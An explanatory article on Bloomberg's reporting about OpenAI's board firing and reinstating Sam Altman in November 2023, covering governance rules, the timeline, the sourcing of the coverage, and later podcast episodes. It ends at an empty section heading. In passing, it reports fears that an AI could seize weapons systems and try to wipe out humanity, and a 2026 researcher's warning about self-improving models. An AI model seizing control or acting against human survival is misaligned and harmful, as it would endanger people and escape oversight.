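# Bloomberg's The Big Take on the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

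## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

The Big Take is Bloomberg's daily news podcast, and Bloomberg also uses the name for its long features. Both covered what happened in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. The coverage matters to people who study the governance of AI companies because a nonprofit board used its legal power over a leading AI company to remove its chief executive but could not keep him out. It also matters because the directors explained their reasons so briefly that the public had to rely largely on reporters to learn them.

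### Who could remove whom

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation with no shareholders. Its founding papers, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general, describe a charity "not organized for the private gain of any person".

Building large AI models takes more money than a charity can easily raise, and in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company beneath the nonprofit. Its investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Investors and employees who bought a share signed a partnership agreement that placed the company under the nonprofit's board and bound it to the nonprofit's charitable purposes, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an essay on a Columbia University law blog. Microsoft held a minority stake in another company one level down, and the capped-profit company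 held the majority.

According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in exchange for a share of future profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. A hundredfold return on the first $1 billion would be $100 billion, more than the $80 billion to $90 billion at which press reports valued the whole business in late 2023, so Microsoft was still far from reaching the cap.

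None of this money gave investors a vote. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out that a backer of Microsoft's size would normally ask for a board seat and get one. But OpenAI's directors answered to no owners and had no obligation to give investors a say. Confino (2023), writing in Fortune during the dispute, quoted OpenAI's charter on whom they served instead: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained that the directors also had to decide whether and when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. This was the arrangement in 2023, before OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025.

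Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside and held no equity in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

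The rules for removing a director are in the bylaws of January 2016, which form part of the California filing. The directors were also the corporation's only "members", a status that in a nonprofit carries some of the powers of a shareholder. Only the members could remove a director, and they needed no cause. They could do it by written consent, without notice or a meeting, if enough of them signed to carry a vote with everyone present. The rules were stricter when the same people acted as a board. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice, and a decision without a meeting required the consent of every director. A majority could therefore lawfully remove a colleague without warning by signing as members. Once the colleague had left the board, the remaining directors could dismiss him as an officer by unanimous written consent.

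OpenAI seems to have amended its bylaws at least once before 2023, since the 2016 version allows at most seven directors and the board had nine at the start of 2023. Reporters who examined the rules in November 2023 nevertheless treated the removal clause as still valid.

A majority of the six-member board was four. With Altman and Brockman on one side, all four of the other directors had to agree to remove Altman. The three outsiders made up only half the board, so they could not act without Sutskever.

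The four votes that removed Altman would not have been enough at the start of the year, when the board had nine members and a majority was five. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, technology executive Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd all left the board during 2023. If OpenAI had filled two of their three seats, the board would have had eight members, and the four would still have needed the vote of at least one newcomer.

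### From the video call to the staff letter

The board voted on Thursday 16 November to fire Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The date is from a later retelling, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. According to a post by Brockman that NDTV reprinted, Murati heard the news that night, and Sutskever texted Altman the same night to ask him to talk at noon on Friday.

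At noon on 17 November Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and sent the link at 12:23. On that call Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time.

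In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave the board's reason in a single sentence. After "a deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. They no longer had confidence in his ability to lead, but they gave no example of anything he had misstated or withheld. The announcement also said that a majority of the board was independent. That had become true only that day, when the removals left three outsiders on a board of four instead of six.

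The board had planned for Brockman to stay on as an employee and report to Murati, but he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, followed him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was furious, according to Bloomberg's later reporting, but his public statement on the company's blog was calm. He stressed that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and "full access to everything we need", and he promised to stand by "Mira and the team" (Microsoft, 2023).

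On Saturday the investors were pressing for Altman's return, while he and Brockman prepared in case he did not return. The two were already pitching a new AI company, according to a New York Times report that cited three anonymous sources (Fortune, 2023).

Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, but the directors turned him down. That night they replaced Murati, after two days in the post, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Around the time of the ouster, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became public only in 2026, as evidence in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had inspired many memes.

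Within hours of Shear's appointment, Nadella (2023) announced on X that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team. The post went up at 7:53 a.m. UTC on 20 November, which was 11:53 p.m. on Sunday 19 November in California, so accounts of the offer give two different dates. In the same post, Nadella said he looked forward to working with Shear, so Microsoft was keeping its partnership with OpenAI while hiring Altman. Microsoft soon extended the offer to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

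The staff letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced their demands. They wanted every current director to resign, after first appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was the former congressman who had left the board a few months before. Otherwise, the signatories said, they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently". They added that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees, which made the threat of mass resignation easier to believe.

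The signatories also alleged in the letter that when OpenAI's remaining executives advised the board to step down in favour of a group that could stabilise the company, the directors answered that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Few of the signatories can have been present at this private conversation.

The number of signatures grew through the day from the more than 500 reported in an early Fortune (2023) story. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) reported roughly 745 of about 770 employees. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, gave 747 of 770 by the end of Monday. Both counts are about 97 per cent of staff. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), obtained a copy of the letter but could not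 independently confirm that every signature belonged to an employee. No later account gives a very different total.

### How the board gave way

One of the signatories was Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired. Sutskever publicly apologised on Monday for his part in the firing and wrote that he "never intended to harm OpenAI". He did not say that he would leave the board.

His change of side alone did not reverse the firing, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining board members. Employees, investors and Microsoft had no vote. Under the bylaws, nobody outside the board could remove the three directors, so Altman could return only on terms they accepted.

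The directors were under pressure from several sides. Venture capital investors were looking into legal action, The Irish Times reported, and a day after Shear's appointment the early investor Vinod Khosla called on him to quit. OpenAI's customers were contacting rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers who sent him their CVs. In interviews on Monday, Nadella said he would support Altman at either company and would not oppose his reinstatement, but he made it clear that Microsoft would not accept OpenAI's existing board and governance, as Axios noted. Even so, one person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to find out whether the staff would really leave.

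Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return at about ten o'clock on Tuesday night, 21 November, in California, roughly four days and ten hours after the video call. It was already 22 November on the east coast. Shear, who had held the job for two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased", according to Fortune. Altman never started at Microsoft. He posted that night that joining the company had clearly been "the best path for me and the team" on Sunday evening, but that with a new board and Nadella's support he looked forward to returning to OpenAI.

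The agreement gave the staff most of what they had asked for. Altman became chief executive again, Brockman returned to the company, and Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The staff's letter had suggested Taylor and Hurd as directors. Taylor joined as chair, but Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the other new director. The letter had also called for every director to leave, but D'Angelo, one of the four who had fired Altman, stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back under the deal.

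The new board formally took over on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor each wrote to the staff. Microsoft received a place on the board as a non-voting observer. It had held no such place on 17 November, when the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. He also wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped that they could go on working together.

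The departing directors had also obtained a commitment to an independent investigation. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) described an inquiry into both Altman's conduct and the events that led to his removal, while Taylor, in his message to the staff, promised only "a review of the recent events" under an independent committee of the board. That committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. On 8 December Taylor announced that they had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. It ended in March 2024 with Altman still in charge.

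## What Bloomberg reported while the outcome was open

Bloomberg published its main explanation of the firing, a long feature by its reporters Max Chafkin and Rachel Metz, before anyone knew whether Altman would return. Bloomberg Law, the company's legal news site, posted its copy, *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman’s Shock Ouster From OpenAI* (2023), at noon California time on Monday 20 November. Employees were still signing the staff letter, and OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return 34 hours later.

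The feature carried the Big Take label. A Bloomberg newsletter of the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Inside OpenAI's Shock Firing of Sam Altman* (2023), repeated the feature's opening and invited subscribers to "Read The Big Take" for the story behind the ouster. The Big Take podcast had no episode on OpenAI between 17 and 30 November. Winamp's *The Big Take* lists a round-up of US politics on the day of the firing, five repeats in Thanksgiving week, and then new episodes on the American middle class, Chinese property, the truce in Gaza and homeowners' associations.

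Another Bloomberg programme, Bloomberg Intelligence, also covered OpenAI in its episode of 20 November. According to Podchaser's *OpenAI and Microsoft, Bitcoin, and Planes* (2023), Ed Ludlow, the host of Bloomberg Technology, discussed the weekend's events, and the analyst Mandeep Singh discussed what they meant for competing AI models. That discussion was for investors, while Chafkin and Metz tried to explain why the board had acted.

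Bloomberg's reporters wrote more than one version of the story. Time republished an early one under the headline *What We Know So Far About Why OpenAI Fired Sam Altman*. It quotes a post that Elon Musk made on Sunday but doesn't mention Shear's appointment or the jobs at Microsoft, which both became public late that night. The reporters must have finished it before then, little more than two days after the video call. By Monday they had rewritten the opening. The early version's opening names Murati as Altman's successor and says that executives loyal to him were agitating for his return. On Bloomberg Law's page, that passage no longer names Murati and says that "executives and investors" were agitating.

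### Money, distrust and the last word

Altman and Brockman argued that OpenAI was expanding its business out of necessity. Every question put to ChatGPT uses expensive computing power, Chafkin and Metz explained, and OpenAI could not keep up with demand. It limited how many queries a user could send to its most powerful models in a day. Shortly after the company's first developer conference on 6 November, Altman paused sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, with no date for reopening them. Musk, who had provided much of the early money, had left in 2018 and stopped paying, and Altman had created the capped-profit company to replace his funding with venture capital and, later, money from Microsoft.

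Chafkin and Metz described a board under the control of scientists who worried that OpenAI's expansion was "out of control, maybe even dangerous". They tied part of the board to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of it works on catastrophic risks from AI. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, and McCauley sat on the boards of Effective Ventures and 80,000 Hours, two of its charities. The reporters said such people fear, for example, that a terrorist group could use AI to create a bioweapon or, at the extreme, that an AI could seize weapons systems and try to wipe out humanity. They called the movement "pseudo-philosophical" and described its aim as donating money to head off existential risks, which leaves out its work on global poverty and animal welfare.

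This description is a rather poor fit for the four directors who voted to remove Altman. Only Sutskever was an AI scientist, and Chafkin and Metz reported links to effective altruism only for Toner and McCauley. Removing Altman took all four votes, so those links cannot explain the firing unless Sutskever and D'Angelo had their own reasons. The reporters offered several reasons for Sutskever's vote but none for D'Angelo's.

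Finally, Chafkin and Metz argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure meant a philosophical disagreement could doom the company, which would not normally happen to a company in talks to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. They wrote that the structure put Altman, Microsoft and every customer "at the mercy of a wonky board of directors". They compared OpenAI with Mozilla, Signal and Linux, other technology projects developed by nonprofits, and remarked that open source projects are hard to govern. The comparison is loose, since by 2023 OpenAI kept its leading models closed, and the reporters themselves quoted Musk complaining about this. They concluded that a backlash was "almost inevitable in retrospect" given OpenAI's scale and financial success.

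"Almost inevitable" is too strong, because the structure explains how the directors could fire Altman but not why they did so in November 2023. The nonprofit had controlled the capped-profit company since 2019 without firing a chief executive. The board changed in 2023, when it lost three directors. The early version doesn't mention these departures, and Reid Hoffman, one of the three, appears in it only as an early backer.

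### The evidence for a quarrel over safety

Chafkin and Metz did have evidence of friction, some of it new, and part of it concerned Altman's other businesses. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, had launched in July with the promise that it might one day pay a universal basic income to people who lost work to AI. Altman had also explored starting a company to make AI chips. According to a person familiar with the plan, he had pitched it to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds as an investment that could reach tens of billions of dollars. Ed Ludlow and Ashlee Vance, also of Bloomberg, reported separately that the project was code-named Tigris and was meant to rival Nvidia, the dominant maker of such chips. Altman had sought a multibillion-dollar investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, for a third venture, a company to build AI hardware with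 the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

Chafkin and Metz presented these ventures as potentially enriching Altman and his investors while lying beyond the reach of OpenAI's "safety-conscious board". Their account combines two possible objections. Directors who feared rapid progress in AI could object to a chip company because more chips would speed up that progress. Whatever they thought about AI progress, directors could also object because a chief executive who raises money for a possible supplier to his own company has a conflict of interest. The reporters did not establish which objection the directors had, if either, or how much Altman had told them about the ventures. The second question mattered most because the board had dismissed him for a lack of candour.

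The evidence on Sutskever is more direct. In July he had formed a team at OpenAI to work on controlling future "super intelligent" systems, and he was becoming more vocal about safety. In October, according to a source familiar with the two men's relationship, Altman moved to reduce Sutskever's role at the company. Sutskever resented it, and the quarrel spread to the board. The same source said that some of Altman's announcements at the November conference infuriated Sutskever and people sympathetic to his views. These announcements included customised versions of ChatGPT, which would let anyone create a chatbot for a specialised task. OpenAI had said that it would eventually allow these chatbots to operate on their own.

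Chafkin and Metz noted that safety advocates worry about software that acts without a person approving each step, but also that competitors already offered similar agents. The launch is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had taken an unusual safety risk in November. The demotion in October is better evidence of a quarrel, though Sutskever may have been angry about it for reasons that had little to do with safety. The reporters then wrote that he took his concerns to the board in the days after the conference, but they gave no source and did not report what the concerns were. The rest of the sequence depends on this claim, because nothing else connects his anger to the vote.

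From this material Chafkin and Metz firmly concluded that on Friday "the skeptics won out". This is the safety explanation, that the board fired Altman because it thought OpenAI was building or selling AI too fast to be safe. In the same paragraph they cited a memo to employees from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, that contradicts this explanation. He wrote that the board was not accusing Altman of malfeasance, and he attributed the removal to a "breakdown in communication" rather than a debate over safety.

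The reporters did not try to reconcile the two. They may have had good reason to discount the memo. Lightcap was not a director, and he had to hold the company together, which gave him a strong incentive to tell worried staff and customers that the product was not dangerous. But his account matches the board's announcement, in which the directors complained about Altman's lack of candour and did not mention safety. These were the only two documents Chafkin and Metz cited on the reason for the firing, and both support the honesty explanation, that the board could no longer believe what Altman told it. Their evidence for the safety explanation was the directors' careers, one unnamed source on Sutskever's mood, and their own reading of how the events fitted together.

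A reader could hold both views, since directors who worry about safety depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building. Chafkin and Metz mentioned the charge of dishonesty and noted that the board had given no specifics, but they went back to the conflict over growth without making this argument.

### Microsoft and the investors

The reporting on Microsoft is much firmer. A person familiar with Satya Nadella's thinking told Chafkin and Metz that the news had "blindsided" him and left him "livid", which readers could not have learned from his public statement that Friday. A source described in nearly the same way, perhaps the same person, said that Nadella was advocating Altman's return and would also be interested in backing him in a new venture. The source predicted that many OpenAI engineers would resign within days if the board did not reconsider.

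Most of this proved correct within a day. Nadella backed Altman by offering him a job, though the source had described a different form of support, and nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. The board gave in before any mass resignation took place. The source knew Microsoft's position well, and also had an interest in seeing the prediction published, since the prospect of losing the engineers was the strongest pressure on the directors.

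Over the weekend, some investors thought about marking their stakes in OpenAI down to nothing, according to someone who knew of their talks and spoke to Chafkin and Metz. A write-down changes an investor's own books and takes no money out of the company, but it would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise more. The reporters added that it would have allowed the same investors to put money into a competitor run by Altman. They judged that the idea "seemed designed to pressure the board to resign and bring Altman back". That reading is persuasive, because a value of zero made sense only if Altman and the staff were really going. After he returned, OpenAI completed a deal valuing it at $80 billion, Cade Metz and Tripp Mickle of The New York Times reported in February 2024.

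OpenAI's customers were also worried. Amr Awadallah, the chief executive of Vectara, a start-up that makes chatbots for companies' own data, told the reporters that his firm did not know whether to stay with OpenAI. Others were looking at Llama, Meta's language model. Microsoft's share price had fallen sharply at the end of trading on Friday, and Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, feared that the disruption would slow innovation and so hurt Microsoft.

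The early version made an important error about Microsoft. Chafkin and Metz wrote that Microsoft had bought 49 per cent of OpenAI's equity, but it owned none. In December 2023 their Bloomberg colleagues Dina Bass and Leah Nylen reported that Microsoft had responded to regulators' questions about OpenAI by saying it did not own a stake. The same month, Tim Bradshaw and colleagues at the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had quietly clarified that Microsoft stood to make large profits from its investment but held no shares. Microsoft's minority interest in the business was a capped claim on future profits, without ownership.

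The error made Microsoft's lack of a board seat look stranger than it was, since a partner with a contractual claim on profits has less reason to expect a seat than an owner of nearly half the company. The reporters quoted an interview from earlier that year in which Altman suggested that Microsoft could control OpenAI only by unplugging the servers it rented to the company. He trusted Microsoft to honour its contract. Hours after the early version was finished, Nadella found another means of control when he offered to hire OpenAI's people.

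### Who was talking

Three people appear to have spoken to Chafkin and Metz under their own names. Brockman, who had just resigned as OpenAI's president, answered the phone on Saturday, said "Super heads down right now, sorry" and hung up. The other two, the analyst Jaluria and the customer Awadallah, had no inside knowledge of the board. The remaining quotations from named people came from the conference stage, older interviews and social media, and several were Musk's. In his Sunday post, Musk wrote that Sutskever "has a good moral compass" and would not have taken such drastic action unless he thought it absolutely necessary. Musk was hardly neutral, since he had recruited Sutskever to OpenAI, had fallen out with Altman and had announced his own chatbot, Grok, that same month.

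The reporters cited unnamed sources six times, though some citations may refer to the same person. Two concern Nadella's thinking, two concern Altman's plans for a company to compete with OpenAI and for the chip venture, one concerns the investors' discussions, and one concerns Altman's relationship with Sutskever. Only the source on that relationship might have been close to the directors, and the reporters did not indicate which side that person was on. No source is identified as speaking for the board. Chafkin and Metz wrote that Microsoft and Altman declined to comment, but did not say whether they had asked Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo.

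Reporters on a deadline depend on whoever will talk, and that weekend the people around Altman and Microsoft had good reason to talk while the directors kept silent. The feature's account of Nadella's anger came from someone who knew what he thought, but its account of the directors' motives came from their CVs and a story about Sutskever. The reporters wrote both with the same confidence, so readers had no way to tell that the account of the directors' motives rested on much weaker evidence.

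Other newsrooms soon reported details missing from the early version. On 21 November Cade Metz and colleagues reported in The New York Times that Altman had confronted Toner, a director, over one of her research papers, which discussed OpenAI, and that the directors had disagreed for months about whom to appoint to the vacant seats. Because the board controls the company, the disagreement over seats would have given even a director without strong views on AI risk a reason to take sides. The directors gave no further explanation, and at the end of the month Columbia Journalism Review still described their charge against Altman as unexplained.

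## How later episodes of the podcast explained the firing

On 5 June 2024, six months after Altman's return, The Big Take podcast discussed whether people could trust him. Its host, David Gura, interviewed Ellen Huet, a Bloomberg reporter who had spent months talking to people who know Altman, including investors, mentors and his sister. Bloomberg's summary of the episode, *New Details About Sam Altman’s Past and What They Mean for OpenAI* (2024), mentioned current and former OpenAI employees among those who doubted that he was trustworthy and that he was doing enough to inform the public about AI.

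Huet hosted Foundering, a separate Bloomberg podcast whose 2024 season was about OpenAI, and Gura's episode served partly to introduce it. The episode ran for 43 minutes. *OpenAI Part 1* (Huet, 2024), the first part of the season, covered Altman's rise and his bonds with powerful people in Silicon Valley. It came out the next day and ran for 39 minutes. The lengths suggest that Gura and Huet talked for a few minutes and then played that first part in full. If so, listeners heard far more about Altman's career than about November 2023.

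On 6 June Bloomberg published a companion feature, Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024). It opens in 2005, when Altman was running a small start-up called Loopt and talked his way into a meeting with a mobile phone executive who had never heard of him. In 2023 Bloomberg's reporters had looked for an explanation in the directors' beliefs, but now they looked for one in Altman's character. When an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference in 2023 asked why people should trust him, Altman himself replied, "You shouldn't". Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024) quoted that reply when Huet appeared on the programme in July.

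Bloomberg also had better evidence than in 2023, because one of the directors, Helen Toner, had given an interview in May 2024 to another podcast, The TED AI Show. Huet said it was the first time Toner had publicly and unambiguously accused Altman of lying.

### Foundering's account of the firing

Huet (2024) told the story of the firing in the last part of the season, *OpenAI Part 5*, on 27 June 2024. Huet started with a paper that Toner and her co-authors had published in October 2023, which other newsrooms had mentioned that year. A short passage in the paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded. Shirin Ghaffary, a Bloomberg reporter who worked on the episode, said that parts of the passage presented Anthropic as more careful in how it released its models.

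Huet thought the passage fairly benign, but it upset Altman. Bloomberg reported that he went from director to director seeking support for voting Toner off the board, and that he told some of them a colleague agreed with him when the colleague did not. In one source's example, Altman claimed that a certain director had said Toner obviously had to go, when that director was on Toner's side.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection of the conversations, but did not answer a list of questions about the episode. The reply did not make clear what Altman remembered saying or whether he had tried to remove Toner. Toner had an obvious stake in the dispute, since she was the director he wanted to remove. But the directors could easily ask each other whether Altman had misquoted them.

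Rachel Metz also contributed to the episode. In the November 2023 feature, she and Max Chafkin had presented the firing as a victory for people who feared AI. Metz now said that the directors felt manipulated and decided to get rid of Altman instead of Toner, which is close to the honesty explanation.

This account suggests the trouble began with the quarrel over the paper, which does not fit a clip of Toner that Huet played. Toner said that when Altman started working against her, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, "after years of this kind of thing". The quarrel may explain why they acted that autumn, but they already distrusted him before it.

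Sutskever and Toner talked, and two more directors joined them. The four planned in secret because they suspected that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he knew. They kept the plan from Brockman because he was Altman's ally, and they told Microsoft only a few minutes before they told Altman.

Reid Hoffman, who had left the board early in 2023, thought it was incompetent not to consult Brockman. He argued that a board should want to hear from the member who disagrees, and that three of the four directors had no real experience on other boards. When Huet pointed out that a few of them had served on other boards, Hoffman said he meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies. His point about Brockman is stronger, because Brockman might have corrected a mistake. But it assumes that the directors could consult him without alerting Altman, which they evidently did not believe.

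Huet was more cautious about Sutskever's motives than Chafkin and Metz. She said that nobody could know what he was thinking, and suggested only that he acted "maybe because of his beliefs about AI safety". Ghaffary agreed that his full motive was still unknown. The episode gives more detail about why he changed sides. Of the four directors who fired Altman, only he worked at OpenAI, and when he called a staff meeting on the Sunday, almost nobody came. That evening Brockman's wife, Anna, tearfully pleaded with Sutskever in the lobby to bring Altman back, a scene Huet took from The Wall Street Journal.

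Foundering also gave a financial reason for signing the staff letter. Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their equity. Ghaffary said that the sale could have created a class of "basically overnight millionaires", and that certain investors were threatening to pull out unless Altman came back. Huet added that anyone who had not yet signed would have felt pressure once 95 per cent of their colleagues had. Metz thought the support seemed sincere, and it may well have been, but the letter is poor evidence on whether Altman had misled the board, since most signers had no way of knowing.

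### "Sam is slippery"

Huet's own view was that "Sam is slippery". She argued that people cannot be sure he means what he says. Her main example was his promise that OpenAI's board could dismiss him. At a staff meeting in 2019, Altman asked Hoffman, who had just joined the board, what he would do if Altman was not doing his job. Hoffman said he would help him, but Altman pressed him until he said he would fire him. In 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

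At Davos in January 2024, after the board had fired him, Altman told Brad Stone of Bloomberg that it was still important for some body to be able to do so, but he added the condition that this body "has got to have some accountability too". Huet heard this as a retreat from his earlier position. That is a little harsh, because a chief executive can accept a board's right to dismiss him and still believe that it used the right badly.

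She made a similar argument about openness. In 2023 Altman had said that people deserved "basically as much time asking questions as they want". At Davos, when Stone asked OpenAI's Anna Makanju what the five days had been like for her, Altman cut in to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera".

The episodes also gave examples from outside the boardroom. The actress Scarlett Johansson had refused to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and complained when OpenAI released a voice that sounded much like hers. Altman had spoken in favour of giving people money without conditions, but had set conditions on financial help to his sister. A person who knew him told Huet that Altman wanted to be "world emperor".

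This material makes the directors' complaint more believable, but it does not establish why they fired Altman. Some of the events happened after the vote, and Huet did not show that the directors knew about the others. A post by Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee, is more directly relevant to the complaint. Irving wrote just after the firing that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions, and had deceived and manipulated others. He gave no examples and did not respond when Bloomberg asked him to clarify. Huet conceded that "we may never know exactly" what the board meant by its charge.

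### The directors as purists

The podcast returned to the subject on 6 January 2025 with a very different explanation. Gura's guest was Josh Tyrangiel, who had just conducted a long interview with Altman for Bloomberg. Tyrangiel had a theory about the firing. He called the directors "purists" and thought that a clash was bound to come, because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit. Such a board, on his theory, would sooner end the company than lower its standard. He described Altman as determined not to let it fail. (The machine-made transcript of the episode has "determined to let it fail", which reverses the sense.)

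Tyrangiel offered the theory as a hunch, based on OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit. The best support for it is the staff's claim, in November 2023, that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Skeet (2023), a specialist in leadership ethics writing in Fortune a few days after the dispute ended, took the remark as the directors' real view. Skeet argued that OpenAI had designed its board to keep profit out of such decisions, and that the employees were probably more interested in profit than the directors were.

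But calling an outcome consistent with a mission means only that the mission permits it. The directors' conduct also counts against the theory. If they had preferred the end of OpenAI to Altman's return, they could have refused him and let the staff leave. Instead they negotiated, and Huet reported that once they saw they had lost, they settled for concessions such as keeping Altman off the board until an investigation had looked into his conduct. Adam D'Angelo, one of the supposed purists, stayed on the board. Like the November 2023 feature, the theory also doesn't explain why the clash happened when it did.

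The episode does not mention the board's complaint about Altman's candour. This is a serious omission, because it was the only reason the board had published for firing him, and Tyrangiel had asked Altman about it in the interview that he and Gura were discussing. Someone who followed the story only on The Big Take podcast would have heard in June 2024 that people doubted Altman's word, and seven months later that he had clashed with a board of idealists.

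### What Altman told Bloomberg

Altman himself came close to Tyrangiel's theory in the published interview. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passages at length in *OpenAI #10*. Altman said that the old board was "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI going wrong". He attributed the remark about destroying the company to one director and called it "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He added that the directors may also have believed that AGI was close and that OpenAI was not handling it responsibly. He conceded that parts of OpenAI's original conception, including its structure, had not worked at all.

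Altman himself was now offering the safety explanation. He may believe it, but it also does him less harm, since a chief executive can survive a disagreement about the dangers of AI more easily than a finding that he misled his board.

Tyrangiel asked what the directors had meant when they said that Altman was not consistently candid. Altman first addressed claims that he had kept the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from the board. He said he had "a different memory and interpretation" of that, though he had certainly not told the directors that it was going to be a huge deal. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quoted another passage, in which Altman recalled that his own team had opposed the launch and told him, "It's a bad decision. It's not ready." The staff may have meant only that the product was not good enough yet, but a board responsible for safety would have wanted to know that the chief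 executive was overruling his staff.

Altman then said that he'd had "issues with various board members" over what he saw as conflicts of interest or other problematic behaviour, and that they were unhappy with how he had tried to get them off the board. "Lesson learned on that," he added. This confirms an important part of Foundering's account. OpenAI's spokesperson had said only that Altman remembered the conversations differently, but Altman now acknowledged trying to remove more than one director. He did not say that he had misreported one director's views to another, so that part of the dispute remained open. Mowshowitz thought Altman had probably lied to directors about each other to build a majority, but the interview alone does not establish this.

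Altman denied that he had been "sneaky". He conceded only that, because he was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". The directors had said in their announcement that his lack of candour hindered their work. Altman and the directors therefore agree that the board did not know enough, but disagree about whether he meant to keep it that way.

Altman, in turn, accused the board of dishonesty. He said two directors phoned him on the Saturday to discuss his return. He was furious and refused, then agreed on condition that the whole board quit, a demand he now regrets. The demand also makes Huet's criticism look fairer, since Altman had promised to answer to that board. He said the directors kept telling him through Sunday that the deal was nearly done and that they were only waiting for legal advice. That night they announced Emmett Shear as chief executive, which Altman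 called "real deception".

Mowshowitz rejected this version. He argued that Altman and his allies had set public deadlines the directors could not meet, and that Shear, whom the directors chose as temporary chief executive, was quite willing to help Altman come back. A news clip in Foundering partly supports Altman's complaint, because it dates the board's search for a new chief executive to Saturday night, while the talks with him were still going on. But the directors faced a demand that they all resign, so they had good reason to look for someone else in case the talks failed. The search would have been deceptive only if they had already decided against Altman while telling him he was coming back, and Altman offered no evidence that they had.

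Altman was gentler in *Reflections*, a blog post from the same week, where he called the firing "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". In the interview he accused a member of the old board of "leaking fake news to the press", but in the passages Mowshowitz quoted he did not say which reports were false.

### A warning from inside, September 2026

In September 2026 Sarah Holder, one of the podcast's hosts, and her Bloomberg colleague Mike Shepard discussed a safety warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had left Anthropic and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving models that could threaten human survival, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were still at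 Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In 2023 Bloomberg's reporters had inferred the OpenAI directors' fears from their careers, but Holder and Shepard did not have to guess at Coxon's motive because he spoke openly about the danger of extinction. Unlike the directors, who could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Coxon could only resign and warn the public.

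## What testimony and documents have shown since

### The WilmerHale review

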